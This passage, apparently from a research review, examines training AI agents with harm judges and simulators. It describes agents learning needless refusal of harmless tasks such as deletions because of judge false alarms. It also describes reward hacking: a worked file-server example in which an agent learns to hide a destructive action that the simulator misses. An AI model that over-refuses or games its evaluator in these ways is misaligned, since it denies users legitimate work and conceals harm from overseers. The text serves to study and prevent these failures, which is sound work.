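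Causal mistakes made up 71.6% of the errors that Sun and colleagues found in the projected events, but this figure doesn't show how often the projections were wrong. Nobody compared the projections with real outcomes on a large scale. The win rates measure GPT-4o's preferences, so they are much weaker evidence of prevented harm than the purchases in RLHS.

### False alarms can teach needless refusal

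If an agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing a harmless task and 0 for refusing it, and the judge flags a share $f$ of finished tasks with a penalty of $\lambda$ each, the average reward for acting is $1 - \lambda f$. This is higher than the reward for refusing only if $f$ is below $1/\lambda$. In the next example, $\lambda$ is 3.

| Harmless task | Number | False-alarm rate | Average reward for acting | Reward for refusing |
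|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edits | 900 | 1% | 0.97 | 0 |
| Deletions | 100 | 40% | −0.20 | 0 |

The overall false-alarm rate is only 4.9%, but the agent learns to refuse every deletion. If refusing a harmless task carried a penalty of 0.5, acting would again be the better choice. Designers therefore need many harmless tasks that look risky, and a penalty for refusing them.

There is some evidence for this effect in chat models. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) trained models on harm probabilities from a commercial judge called Jev. Some runs sent Jev's uncertain cases to GPT-4o-mini, which flagged as harmful 58% of the harmless answers among such cases in a human-labelled sample. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% and 26% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests in the two runs with Jev alone, and 39% and 50% in the two that also used GPT-4o-mini. Refusals can also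 increase for other reasons. With Jev alone, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on these requests rose from 18% to 48% and 77%, although Jev made no confident false alarms in the main offline test.

Including harmless tasks in training does not guarantee a good balance between refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training with harmless, borderline and harmful requests. Refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, but compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later training stage recovered most of the lost compliance but reversed about half of the gain in refusals. For agents, *AgentBoundary* (2026) reports completed tasks, forbidden side effects and needless refusals separately, and counts a refusal as needless only if the agent still had a safe way to finish the task.

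False alarms can also obscure the real danger. When Gallego added false warnings to half of the harmless steps, the average safety score fell by 15%, and the score in the worst environment fell by 59%. Because those warnings were random, the agent could discount some of them by comparing runs. A judge that always flags deletions makes the same mistake in every run, so the agent can't discount it that way.

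### Agents can learn the harm a simulator leaves out

Now suppose the agent trains against a simulator and has three ways to free disk space. It can check the files and delete only real leftovers, which is slower and earns a task reward of 0.8. It can delete `tmp_export_old`, or it can move the folder to `/tmp`, which is on another disk and which the server empties every night. The last two earn 1 and both destroy the invoices. With $\lambda = 2$, the averages are:

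| Method | Share of runs before training | Simulator reveals the harm | Simulated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check first | 50% | No harm to reveal | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Delete the folder | 45% | 90% of the time | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Move it to `/tmp` | 5% | Never | 1.0 | −1.0 |

Before training, the simulator reveals 81% of the harms. Training then favours the method with the highest simulated reward, so the agent learns to move the folder every time. All of its runs are now harmful, and the simulator reveals none of the harm. A diff taken straight after the run would miss it too. In this case, the designer could advance the sandbox's clock, let the nightly clean-up run, and then take the second snapshot.

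Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, measured how errors in simulated rewards affect agents that write machine-learning programs. They describe a simulated reward as $\hat r = r + b + \xi$, where $r$ is the true reward, $b$ is a consistent bias and $\xi$ is random noise. Under their assumptions, the bias limits performance however long the agent trains. They trained a 9-billion-parameter agent with three kinds of reward and scored each version by its average percentile in past competitions.

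| Reward | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Real execution | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| World model alone | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| World model, corrected with about 10% real execution | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

The small share of real runs more than closed the gap. Adding real runs might help less with hidden harm, because the main correction adjusts the simulator's scores without reversing their order. In the file-server example, the correction could make moving the folder score the same as checking first, but never lower. Only the real runs could penalise the move, and only if the harness waited for the clean-up.

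Agents exploit simulators in practice. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained tool-using agents with a simulated user. When the user's replies were very predictable, the agent earned higher training rewards but became worse at the real task. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes how simulators become less accurate as agents reach unfamiliar states, though it also cites a case in which training in simulation beat training in the real environment on office tasks.

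A judge's blind spot can have a similar effect. Lee and colleagues used Qwen3Guard as a reference to track harmful answers that Jev confidently passed. These answers became rarer in all 11 runs trained on Jev's probabilities. When the researchers turned the probabilities into yes-or-no rewards, the share of such answers rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. Adding a stronger judge may not help, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of ten such misses that people had confirmed.

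### What the training studies measured

| Study | What it trained | Evidence behind the reward | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Advice chatbots | The simulated result of a user's choice | Benefit to simulated users and to people |
| Sun and colleagues | Chat models | Projected social effects | Another model's preferences |
| Wang, Lu and colleagues | An agent that uses a computer | Screenshots and some live checks | Completed tasks |
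| Agarwal and colleagues | Tool-using agents | Whole trajectories | Harm, refusals and completed tasks |
| Yang and colleagues | Research agents | Predicted and real scores | Competition scores |

No study in the table trained a tool-using agent on simulated harm and then measured real harm. SafeAgent comes closest because it trained on emulated runs, but its emulator supplied the risky circumstances, not the consequences. JANUS rewarded forecasts that improved verdicts, but it trained a guard rather than the agent. The claim that training on simulated consequences would make tool-using agents safer is therefore an inference, mostly from studies of advice.

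In a direct test, researchers would train three copies of one agent on the same tasks with the same judge, changing only what the judge reads. For the first copy, the judge would read only the recorded diff. For the second, it would also read simulated later effects. For the third, it would read the true later effects from a sandbox that keeps running. The researchers would then compare the copies' real harm and needless refusals on new tasks, including tasks where an agent could cause harm in ways the simulator is known to miss.
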